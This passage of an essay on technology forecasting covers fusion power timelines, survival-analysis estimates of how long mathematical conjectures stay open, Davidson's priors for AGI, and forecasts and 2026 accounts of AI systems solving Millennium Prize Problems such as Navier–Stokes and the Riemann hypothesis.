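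Fermi's ten per cent was his estimate of the chance that a chain reaction was possible at all. It gave no date, though it is sometimes quoted as a forecast that fission was far away. A low estimate can be sensible and still be out of date within weeks if an experiment that would settle the question is cheap and someone is about to run it. By 1942 Fermi could predict almost exactly which layer of the pile would make the reaction self-sustaining, because the remaining task was to reduce neutron losses he could measure.

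### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky builds on these two histories in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students sitting alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks the students held back because they were afraid of looking foolish. People leave a building when a fire alarm sounds, even though most alarms are false, because everyone knows that the others have heard it too and leaving is no longer embarrassing.

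He argues that nothing will do the same for AGI, so people who plan to start preparing when it is clearly near will wait too long. Historically, he says, a key technology has very often seemed decades away five years before it appeared, to the public, to most scientists and even to the people who were about to build it. One reason he gives is that the date depends on what the best-informed group knows, while everyone else judges by what they know themselves. Another is that people judge a problem's difficulty by the tools they have now, as Rutherford did with his proton beams, although better tools may be only a few years off. He adds that the signs that would persuade a sceptical researcher, such as seeing how to build AGI with present methods, appear only at the very end.

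Yudkowsky also tested the confidence of a conference panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, they named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems at the time scored 50 to 60% on these. Within months a system reached about 70%, and others reached roughly 90% in 2019, probably just after the two years had run out.

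He takes the silence as a sign that the researchers had no model of progress behind their long forecasts, because anyone who can say what will be impossible in ten years should easily be able to say what will be impossible in two. That is a fair challenge in software, where a new method can spread in weeks, but it has less force when the technology is a large machine. We can predict without a theory of plasma that a fusion plant will not be supplying a city with electricity in two years if its construction has not started.

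Flight and fission support parts of the argument. Newcomb did not know about the wind tunnel in Dayton, and almost nobody outside the project knew about the pile in Chicago. But Wilbur Wright in 1901 and Szilard in December 1938 knew about as much as anyone alive, and they were surprised too. Access to the best knowledge seems to have helped only after the critical finding had been made, and not much before. The evidence on Fermi is weaker than the essay suggests. Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying in about 1940 that energy from fission was fifty years off, if it was possible at all, but admits he has lost the citation.

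The premise also doesn't give forecasters the probability they need, which is how often a technology that seems distant arrives soon. It gives how often a technology that arrived had seemed distant. Suppose experts call 100 problems distant and 20 close, and within five years researchers solve 10 of the distant problems and 5 of the close ones. Two thirds of the solved problems had seemed distant, but the experts were right about 90% of the problems they called distant, and a problem they called close was two and a half times as likely to be solved. How much this matters depends on how many problems seemed distant and stayed unsolved, of which fusion is the best known.

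### Fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The hydrogen bomb showed in 1952 that people could produce fusion on Earth. To produce steady power, a reactor must keep a plasma, a gas of charged particles, at around a hundred million degrees. The plasma must also stay dense enough for long enough that the reactions release more energy than the plasma loses.

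At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. The next year Richard Post, who worked on fusion in California, wrote that many of his American colleagues expected to master the scientific and technical problems, perhaps in the next few years. In January 1958 British physicists announced that a machine called ZETA was producing neutrons, and Cockcroft, by then head of the laboratory, said he was 90% certain that they came from fusion in the hot plasma. By May further tests had shown that most of them did not, so what had seemed that winter to be a sign that fusion power was near was a false alarm.

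Other experts were less hopeful. At Geneva in 1958, Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, warned that difficulties with the machinery might keep fusion from being economic before the end of the century. His warning, now rarely repeated, was right, but he knew no more than Bhabha about which reactor design would work. Judged by its open problems, fusion in 1958 looked no harder than flight had looked to Wilbur Wright in 1901, and arguably easier, since physicists already knew the reaction they wanted.

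The plasma in fusion experiments lost heat far faster than early theories predicted, but physicists still made progress. They measure it by multiplying the plasma's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat, and the best machines raised that product more than a thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. Fusion power remained unsolved throughout, so a yes-or-no record of whether it was solved would not have shown this progress.

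### A date that depends on money

In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan in which the date of fusion power depended on the budget. It set out five levels of effort. At the highest, a demonstration power plant would be running in 1990, and at the next three in 1993, 1998 and 2005. At the lowest, the country might never have one. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant around the end of the century, but it never appropriated the money the law called for. Spending on magnetic fusion fell in real terms for most of the next two decades.

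Supporters of fusion often cite the plan to show that the field did not fail, because nobody funded the schedule. They are logically right that a forecast of 1998 that depends on a certain level of spending cannot be proved wrong if nobody spends the money, but it cannot be proved right either, and there is some evidence against it. The United States did build one of the large machines the programme depended on, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, which was meant to release about as much fusion power as went into heating its plasma. Its best result, in 1994, was about a quarter of that power. A European machine, JET, reached about two thirds in 1997. More money might have bought a larger machine sooner, but the plan's dates also assumed that the plasma would behave as predicted, and it behaved worse.

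To get a single date from a conditional forecast, a reader has to estimate how likely the condition is. Suppose an observer in 1976 had seen a 20% chance of the funding needed for a plant by 1998, and had put the chance of success by then at 60% with that funding and 5% without it. The overall chance of a plant by 1998 would have been 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 16%, so quoting the date without the condition would have made an unlikely outcome sound expected.

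Funding also tends to increase after research produces results, which makes a forecast's funding condition harder to separate from the forecast itself. The US government spent heavily on fission only after physicists had measured the neutrons it released and had reason to think a bomb was possible. The Wright brothers needed very little money. Extra spending probably shortens the wait most when researchers already know what to build, and in 1976 fusion researchers only partly knew this.

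### Ignition and the dates since

On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a capsule of fusion fuel and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. This was ignition, a goal the laboratory had planned to reach by 2012. The result settled a scientific question but fell far short of what a power plant needs. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for that shot. If a plant turned 40% of the fusion energy into electricity, it would recover about 1.3 megajoules, less than one two-hundredth of what it had used. A plant would also have to fire several times a second, whereas the facility fires about once a day. Later shots there have yielded more than 8 megajoules, which is still far too little to recover the energy the lasers draw.

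The companies building reactors mostly use other designs. By the end of 2025, they and the public programmes had announced target dates from 2027 to 2040.

| Project | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, US) | More fusion power than heating power in the plasma | 2027 |
| Helion (US) | Electricity for Microsoft | 2028 |
| ARC (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, US) | Power plant in Virginia | Early 2030s |
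| ITER (international, in France) | Start of research, then deuterium–tritium fuel | 2034, then 2039 |
| STEP (UK) | Prototype power plant | 2040 |

These dates refer to different achievements. SPARC could meet its target without producing any electricity, and ITER has no equipment for generating it. Headlines saying that fusion "arrived" in 2027 and that it was due in 2040 could therefore both be accurate.

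Researchers can already make hot plasmas, but they must solve three more problems to build a working fusion plant. First, no fusion machine has yet produced more electricity than it consumes. Second, the walls must survive years of bombardment by fast neutrons, which knock atoms out of place and make metals brittle, and engineers have no source of such neutrons strong enough to test materials for a plant's lifetime. Third, tritium fuel is scarce. A plant producing a gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium in a year of continuous running, while the world's civilian stock is probably around 30 kilograms and loses more than 5% a year to radioactive decay. Each plant will therefore have to breed its own tritium from lithium in the reactor wall, and nobody has shown a complete system that makes as much as the reactor burns. Companies that plan to use other fuels would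 avoid much of this problem, but they need hotter plasmas.

Past forecasts are a reason for caution. In 2006 the ITER partners expected a first plasma in 2016. In 2024 they expected research to start in 2034, which was still ten years away, although the machine will now be more complete when it starts. Commonwealth Fusion Systems began in 2018, aiming to run its test machine by 2025, and Helion said in 2021 that its seventh prototype would generate net electricity in 2024. Both missed their dates. A delay of two or three years is ordinary for a first-of-its-kind machine and does not show that the design will fail. The companies also have stronger superconducting magnets, which Bhabha lacked and which allow a smaller reactor. I would not reject their dates just because earlier forecasters were wrong, but I would expect delays, with longer ones for a power plant than for a first plasma.

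### What a fair sample would need

Counting fusion as one failure against two surprises, flight and fission, gives a tally that depends heavily on how often forecasts are made. Someone who announced every five years from 1955 to 2020 that no fusion plant would be running within five years would have been right all fourteen times. Someone who did the same for powered flight from 1800 onwards would have been right twenty times before being wrong in 1900. Sceptics can build up an excellent record this way without any insight, and they will still miss the technology's arrival.

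A fair test would begin with a list of unsolved problems compiled at a known date, before anyone could tell which would become famous. Each problem would need a forecast from that time, with a probability and a date, and a definition of success precise enough to prevent later disputes over terms like Newcomb's "long distances". Researchers would then follow every problem, including abandoned ones, to the same closing date. They would have to separate insiders' forecasts from those of newspaper editors and record whether any promised funding arrived. The problems should also come from unrelated fields, because several surprises in mathematics, or several missed dates for driverless cars, may have a single cause.

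In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel check the list in 2002, and the panel judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had. The list contains only forecasts that things would arrive, so it can't be used to measure how often "decades away" is wrong. The results do suggest that confident optimism about technology in general was wrong at least as often as it was right, and that accuracy varied a good deal by field.

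The calculation also has to include problems that are still open. If the hazard rate is constant, it is usually estimated as the number of successes divided by the total years that all the problems stayed open. If flight is dated from Lilienthal's first glides in 1891, the nuclear chain reaction from Szilard's patent in 1934 and fusion from the first organised programmes in 1951, then flight took 12 years and the chain reaction 8. Those two alone give a rate of 2 in 20, or 10% a year. Including fusion's 75 years lowers it to 2 in 95, or about 2%, so leaving fusion out multiplies the rate by almost five. The estimate also depends on the starting dates. If flight is instead dated from 1799, when George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aircraft, the rate with fusion included falls to about 1%.

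## How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematics supplies a fairer sample of problems than most fields do. A conjecture is a precise statement that someone believes but nobody has proved. It usually has a known starting date, and mathematicians seldom argue for long about whether a proof has settled it. Several people have therefore tried to use dates alone to estimate how long a problem will stay open.

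In December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* when P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science, would be solved. The problem is whether a computer that can check an answer quickly can always find one quickly too. Checking a completed Sudoku takes seconds, for instance, but solving it can take far longer. Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely in 1971. Arbesman and Courtland recorded how long 18 solved mathematical problems had stayed open and calculated what share had been solved within any given number of years. They concluded that P versus NP had roughly a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. It was still open in late November 2026, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026).

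### What the solved problems leave out

A reader of the magazine's website soon pointed out that the method used only solved problems. Suppose mathematicians pose 100 conjectures in the same year, each with a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, so the true median wait is 69 years. After 50 years they will have solved about 39, half of them within 22 years. A historian who studies only those 39 will put the typical wait at 22 years, because the estimate leaves out the other 61, which have already been open for 50 years.

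Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to fix this by using a larger set that included open problems. They took about 160 conjectures from Wikipedia's list and dropped 16 whose dates they could not establish. Of the remaining 144, 60 had been proved or disproved by January 2012 and 84 were still open. In their best simple model, each open conjecture has a constant chance of about 1% a year of being settled, which means an average wait of 100 years.

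Hisano and Sornette had limited confidence in this result. The number of new conjectures on the list had grown by about 2% a year, roughly as fast as the world's population, which they used as a proxy for the number of mathematicians. Most conjectures are therefore too recent to have waited long for a solution. If conjectures are solved at a rate of 0.01 a year and the supply of new ones grows at 0.02, the number solved after a wait of τ years is proportional to e^(−0.03τ). The average wait among solved conjectures is then 33 years, although the true average is 100. They concluded that the growth in new conjectures essentially hides the true distribution of waits.

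The same assumptions allow a quick check of their rate. In the long run, the ratio of solved to open conjectures should equal the hazard rate divided by the growth rate. They fitted their model after removing all waits shorter than 20 years, which left 42 solved and 80 open conjectures. With a growth rate of 0.02, those counts imply a hazard rate of about 0.0105, while the full set of 60 solved and 84 open would imply about 0.014. They made this cut because the list probably misses many conjectures that mathematicians settled within a few years and then forgot. But the 1% therefore describes well-known problems that stayed open for at least 20 years, and a complete record would probably show a higher rate.

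The data also could not establish that the rate is constant. Three other curves fitted about as well, including the lognormal, under which a conjecture that has been open for a century or more becomes less and less likely to be resolved in any given year.

Bolton, replying to the original article in *New Scientist* in February 2011, objected that there are now more mathematicians, with better tools, so old waiting times are a poor guide to new ones. This is plausible, but the number of conjectures has grown too, and the number of people working on each one may have changed much less. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, looked at 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in the wait over the decades. The waits included two years for the art gallery problem, which asks how many guards are needed to watch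 every part of a gallery, and 387 years for Kepler's conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres. Because the sample left out open and disproved conjectures, it has much the same bias as Arbesman and Courtland's. The study therefore offers only weak support for a constant rate.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

Medical researchers have long had a similar problem. When a trial ends, some patients are still alive, and nobody knows how long they will live. Leaving them out, or counting them as dead on the last day, would make the treatment look worse than it is. The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses the fact that they survived at least until the trial ended.

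For conjectures, it estimates the share still open at each age. At every age at which someone solved a conjecture, the researcher counts how many conjectures were still open and under observation just before, and calculates what fraction of them survived. Multiplying these fractions together gives

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

up to age t, where n is the number under observation at each such age and d the number solved. A conjecture that is still open today counts in n up to its present age and then drops out. Here are five invented conjectures, three solved and two open:

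| Age in years | What happens to one conjecture | Under observation just before | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Solved | 5 | 80% |
| 20 | Still open today | 4 | 80% |
| 40 | Solved | 3 | 53% |
| 60 | Still open today | 2 | 53% |
| 90 | Solved | 1 | 0% |

At age 40, one of the three remaining conjectures is solved, so the estimated share still open falls by a third, from 80% to about 53%. It does not drop below half until age 90, which makes the estimated median 90 years. Using only the three solved conjectures would have given a median of 40.

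In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal (2020) applied the estimator to conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. The research group AI Impacts collected the conjectures in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the result closely. The last point, at 750 years, was zero, as in the invented example. Bergal left it out of the fit because the spreadsheet could not handle a zero.

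A half-life of 117 years means a hazard rate of 0.693/117, or about 0.6% a year. At that rate, a given open conjecture has a chance of 1 − e^(−0.059), or about 6%, of being resolved in the next ten years. Hisano and Sornette's rate gives a half-life of 69 years and a 9.5% chance per decade. The estimates differ this much even though both groups took their conjectures from Wikipedia, so a forecaster should allow for at least that much error before considering the particular problem.

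Bergal lists several biases that the estimator cannot remove. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. They may also be more likely to call a conjecture notable if it was unusually hard, which would make the estimate too long. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The estimator also assumes that a conjecture posed twenty years ago is as likely to be solved from now on as older conjectures were when they were twenty years old, which is false if mathematicians are getting better at their work.

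### 41% or 11%

Hisano and Sornette forecast a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. They called the earlier estimate of 50% rather optimistic but of the right order of magnitude. They said they combined the constant rate with the growth in the number of mathematicians, but they did not show the calculation.

The figure matches the chance of solving a new problem within 53 years, the time from 1971 to 2024. At a constant rate of 0.01 per year, that chance is 1 − e^(−0.53), or 41%. This would have been a reasonable forecast in 1971, but by 2012 everyone knew that the first 41 years had passed without a solution, and only 12 remained. At the same rate, the chance of a solution in those 12 years was 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

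Growth in the number of mathematicians does not fully explain the gap. If the rate had been 0.01 in 1971 and had then risen by 1.8% a year, Hisano and Sornette's figure for population growth, an open conjecture would have had about a 24% chance of being solved between 2012 and 2024. A 41% chance over 12 years would require a rate of 0.044, more than four times their estimate.

The problem stayed open, which slightly favours the lower figure. A forecaster who gave an 11% chance of a solution had given this outcome 89%, while one who gave 50% had given it 50%, so the result multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 1.8. The better reason to prefer 11% is that it takes account of the 41 years that had already passed.

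### Forecasting from age alone

Someone with no list of similar problems can still use the age of the problem itself. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. His answer, the rule of succession, is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

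If each year a problem stays open counts as a failed trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a problem that has been open for n years a 1/(n + 2) chance of being solved in the next year and a T/(n + T + 1) chance of being solved in the next T years. The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old when it was proved with the help of Anthropic's model Claude in November 2026. For a problem of that age, the rule gives 1/169 for the next year and 10/178, about 6%, for the next decade.

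The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same numbers with a different argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) sets out the argument in steps. An observer comes across something at some point between its beginning and its end. If nothing is special about that moment, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the span. There is then a 95% chance that it falls in the middle 95%, in which case the time remaining is between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times that age. The same assumption gives the rule applied earlier to the Riemann hypothesis, that something t years old has a T/(t + T) chance of ending within T years. For t = 167 and T = 10, the chance is 10/177, again about 6%.

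In 1996 a reporter asked Gott when the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would win again. According to The New York Times, he answered that they would win after the next two years but before 5077, provided the team still existed. The team won in 2005. Gott's two limits are the 79 years since the 1917 win divided by 39 and multiplied by 39, counted from 1996.

Gott also tested the formula on all 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared. Gott's *Space Longevity* reports that the 95% range was right for 94.55% of them, assuming that none served past the age of 100, with one case undecided. The test is fair because it included everyone in office on one arbitrary date. But the upper end of each range is about 1,500 times its lower end, so the range can be right 95% of the time and still be of little use for planning.

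The argument assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment, but people seldom first hear of a conjecture at a random moment. Lipton and Regan (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, applied the argument to themselves. Regan first heard of P versus NP in 1979, when the problem was eight years old, and by Gott's rule should have been 75% confident of a solution by 2003. Lipton heard of it within months of Cook's paper, and the same rule would have given it a 0.1% chance of staying open as long as it has. He heard of it so early because he worked in the field, whereas other people hear of a problem only because it has stayed open long enough to become famous.

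Lipton and Regan also noticed that Gott's rule conflicts with a constant hazard rate. For a conjecture 87 years old, both Gott's rule and a 1% rate give about a 75% chance that it lasts another 29 years. For anything older, Gott's rule predicts a longer wait. The differences are large for both young and very old problems, as the chance of a solution in the next ten years shows:

| Years open so far | Half-life of 117 years | Rate of 0.01 a year | Laplace's rule | Gott's rule |
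|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 10% | 32% | 33% |
| 55 | 6% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| 167 | 6% | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| 500 | 6% | 10% | 2% | 2% |

Gott's and Laplace's methods agree with the 117-year half-life only because the conjecture happens to be 167 years old. Lipton and Regan thought some factor must invalidate one or both lines of reasoning. One possible factor is that conjectures differ in difficulty, so the average rate of solution falls with age, as in Wu's model of a problem of unknown difficulty. Hisano and Sornette's data are consistent with this. A lognormal curve fitted them about as well as the exponential, and it gives a 167-year-old conjecture a 6% chance of being solved in the next decade instead of 10%.

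For young problems, statistics from real conjectures are a better guide than Laplace's rule. The rule gives any conjecture that has been open for twenty years a 33% chance of being solved, far above anything in the record of well-known conjectures. Its figures are this high because it starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year.

### Davidson's priors for AGI

Davidson started his 2021 forecast of AGI from this weakness. If each year since the field began in 1956 counts as a failed trial, Laplace's rule gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule would also have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten, which is implausibly high given how long ambitious research projects take. The result also depends on the length of a trial. The chance of success within the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month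 trials.

To fix this, Davidson replaced the opening 50% with a lower figure, the first-trial probability, which he took from the record of similar efforts. If that figure is 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the next trial is 1/(N + n). Mathematical conjectures were one of his four comparison groups. Bergal's half-life corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/170, which would give AGI a 6% chance by 2036. Davidson thought conjectures had the best data of the four groups but were the least informative, because he doubted that building AGI resembles proving a theorem. After weighing all four, he chose 1/300, which gives the 4% mentioned earlier.

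The 4% estimate comes from counting each calendar year as a trial. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers as a trial. This raised the chance to 8%, because publications in the field had been growing by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each year contained more trials than usual. Counting each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train a system raised it to 15%, because he expected this amount to grow enormously by 2036. He then combined the three estimates, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and again arrived at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

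The starting date also matters, though less than one might expect. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the chance by 2036 is 12% if the count starts in 1956. It is 19% if the count starts in 2000, when Davidson thinks computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and 3.7% if it starts in 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning in symbols. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, past failures count for less, and the chances for the same three dates are 4.2%, 4.8% and 2.3%.

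A commenter under *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post explaining the model, thinks it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" or to give it a probability that affects all later trials, and calls the approach useless. Davidson answers part of this objection by noting that a forecaster can fix the chance of success over a longer period, such as 10% in the first twenty years, so that it makes no difference whether a trial is a year or a month. But the forecaster must still choose whether to define trials by years, researchers or computation, and that choice alone moved Davidson's central figure from 4% to 15%. Choosing well requires knowledge of what drives progress in AI, and the method was meant to work without that kind of knowledge.

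"Useless" still seems too harsh. Under the model, someone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1% must have thought from the outset that it would probably take many centuries, and should be able to explain why.

### When the solver changes

All these methods assume that future trials will be like past ones. In mathematics, this assumption held up reasonably well for a long time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven famous problems, a small list of the kind a fair test needs. A half-life of 117 years implies that mathematicians would solve about one of the seven in the first 25 years. They solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002.

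In 2026 AI solved at least two more Millennium Prize Problems. One concerns the equations of fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). Another is the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof several independent programs checked (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). At the old rate, the chance that two or more of the remaining six would be solved in the same year was about 1 in 2,000. That calculation wrongly treats the problems as independent. A new kind of solver raised the hazard rate of both at once.

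The change also reached less famous problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results. At Bergal's rate, mathematicians would solve about 24 of 4,000 conjectures in a year. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because some of the 372 are substantial progress and not full solutions, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) notes. Many of the problems were also probably easier than a conjecture with its own Wikipedia entry.

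A forecaster who suspects that the solver has changed can restart the count from the date of the change, much as Davidson considers starting in 2000, but this leaves hardly any trials to count. At the beginning of 2026, Laplace's rule gave the Riemann hypothesis a 6% chance of a proof within ten years if the count started in 1859, and 83% if it started in 2025. To choose between these starting dates, a forecaster would have had to look at what AI systems could already prove and how quickly they were improving, because the dates of past proofs don't show which start is right.

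## Forecasts of when AI would solve hard mathematics

From 2022 onwards, several groups forecast what AI would be able to prove. Their questions had fairly clear answers, many of which came in 2025 and 2026. Most of the forecast dates were too late, some by decades.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

*If Anyone Builds It* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where school students work on six problems worth seven points each. The forecast comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar describes in a post written with the organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI and catastrophic risks, with incentives both to be accurate and to persuade one another. They stopped revising their answers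 on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Three olympiads remained before the end of 2025, so a 2.3% chance overall means less than 1% for each. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together came within a point of gold. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). That was the minimum score for gold, but the near miss in 2024 makes the result hard to attribute to luck.

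One team in the tournament said its members disagreed about AI in general. Those who expected fast progress extrapolated from the latest models, while the others looked back on about 75 years of optimistic predictions, many of them wrong. For the olympiad, the latest models were the better guide. The Ledger's other results are a reason not to generalize from this. It grades prominent public predictions about AI and had settled five by September 2026. The olympiad prediction came true, but the other four gave dates that were too early, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

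### Dates for the Millennium problems

The Millennium Prize Problems are much harder than olympiad problems, and nobody knew in advance that they had solutions within reach. Metaculus users forecast several of them, and a snapshot of *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) shows where those forecasts stood in November 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), published the same month, reports the forecasts of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Traders on Manifold bet play money on *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* and *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the Metaculus record for the months before the proof.

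| When | Forecasters | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Manifold | AI solves a Millennium problem in 2025–2029 | 55% |
| November 2025 | Metaculus (61 people) | Someone solves the next Millennium problem | Median September 2031 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus (20 people) | AI working independently solves one | Median June 2035 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus (21 people) | Someone settles the Riemann hypothesis | Median December 2059 |
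| November 2025 | Expert panel | AI solves a Millennium problem, or substantially helps, by 2040 | 60% |
| February 2026 | Manifold (few traders) | Someone proves the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 | About 25% |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | Someone settles the Riemann hypothesis | Median in the 2040s |
| November 2026, just before the proof | Metaculus | Someone settles the Riemann hypothesis | Median about 2035 |

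The dates 2059 and 2031 are quite consistent. If the hazard rate is constant and the median time to solve one problem is 34 years, the median time to solve the first of six equally hard, independent problems is 34/6, or about 5.7 years. Counted from November 2025, that is the summer of 2031.

Forecasts about the whole list of Millennium Prize Problems did better than forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis, because forecasters didn't have to know which problem would be easiest. On an older Metaculus question, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 forecasters put the chance at 58%. On clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 forecasters put the chance at 1% for the period up to the end of June 2025, and no AI system solved one in that time.

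### Navier–Stokes

Public evidence that AI could do research mathematics built up during 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* traces this evidence through the more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In January, two enthusiasts used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a minor one. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known statement about points in a plane. It announced ten further results on 1 August.

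The first Millennium problem followed in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity and pressure of a fluid change over time, and engineers use them to model air and water. For about ninety years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can form a singularity, a moment at which some quantity, such as the speed at a point, grows without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a singularity can form in finite time. Real water cannot reach infinite speed, so the equations would no longer describe it correctly near a singularity.

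According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard rumours on 1 September that others had solved two Millennium problems, and they set their newest model to work on all the open ones. It solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours, and another model took 17 more to write the proof in a form a computer could check. *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company used 10,000 AI agents. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the problem with AI for almost a year and had made a breakthrough in August. Williams reports that they announced a stronger result than OpenAI's on 20 November.

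September's news was mixed evidence about how soon AI would settle the Riemann hypothesis. In less than four days, AI had solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. But the same model had also tried the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI had no proof to announce.

### From partial results to a proof

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, which we can picture as a point on a plane, and returns another. The points where it returns zero are called its zeros. Mathematicians understand one set of these well. The rest are closely tied to the prime numbers, and Riemann conjectured that they all lie on one vertical line, called the critical line.

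Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains what the hypothesis means for the primes. Suppose each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), independently of the rest. We would then expect about 78,627 primes up to a million, and the actual number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate for primes up to any number n never grows much faster than the square root of n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

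In August 2026, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. After further encouragement, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and proved the weaker result that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. The previous best lower bound was 41.6%.

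The next advance came from OpenAI. Alpöge's timeline of the proof, which Mowshowitz summarises, starts on 6 October with what Alpöge calls OpenAI's Stepanov determinant announcement. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a simple way to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for equations in finite number systems. To find an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, he built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, with each zero repeated many times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero ten times over, there are at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation, which had kept the method from working on the original hypothesis.

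OpenAI's release of that day is better known for its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians already knew that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie less than half a unit from the critical line, but they could not rule out zeros arbitrarily close to that limit. The new proof showed that none is more than 3/8 of a unit away. This limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to 10^16 to roughly 10^14, ignoring factors that grow slowly, while the full hypothesis limits it to roughly 10^8. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

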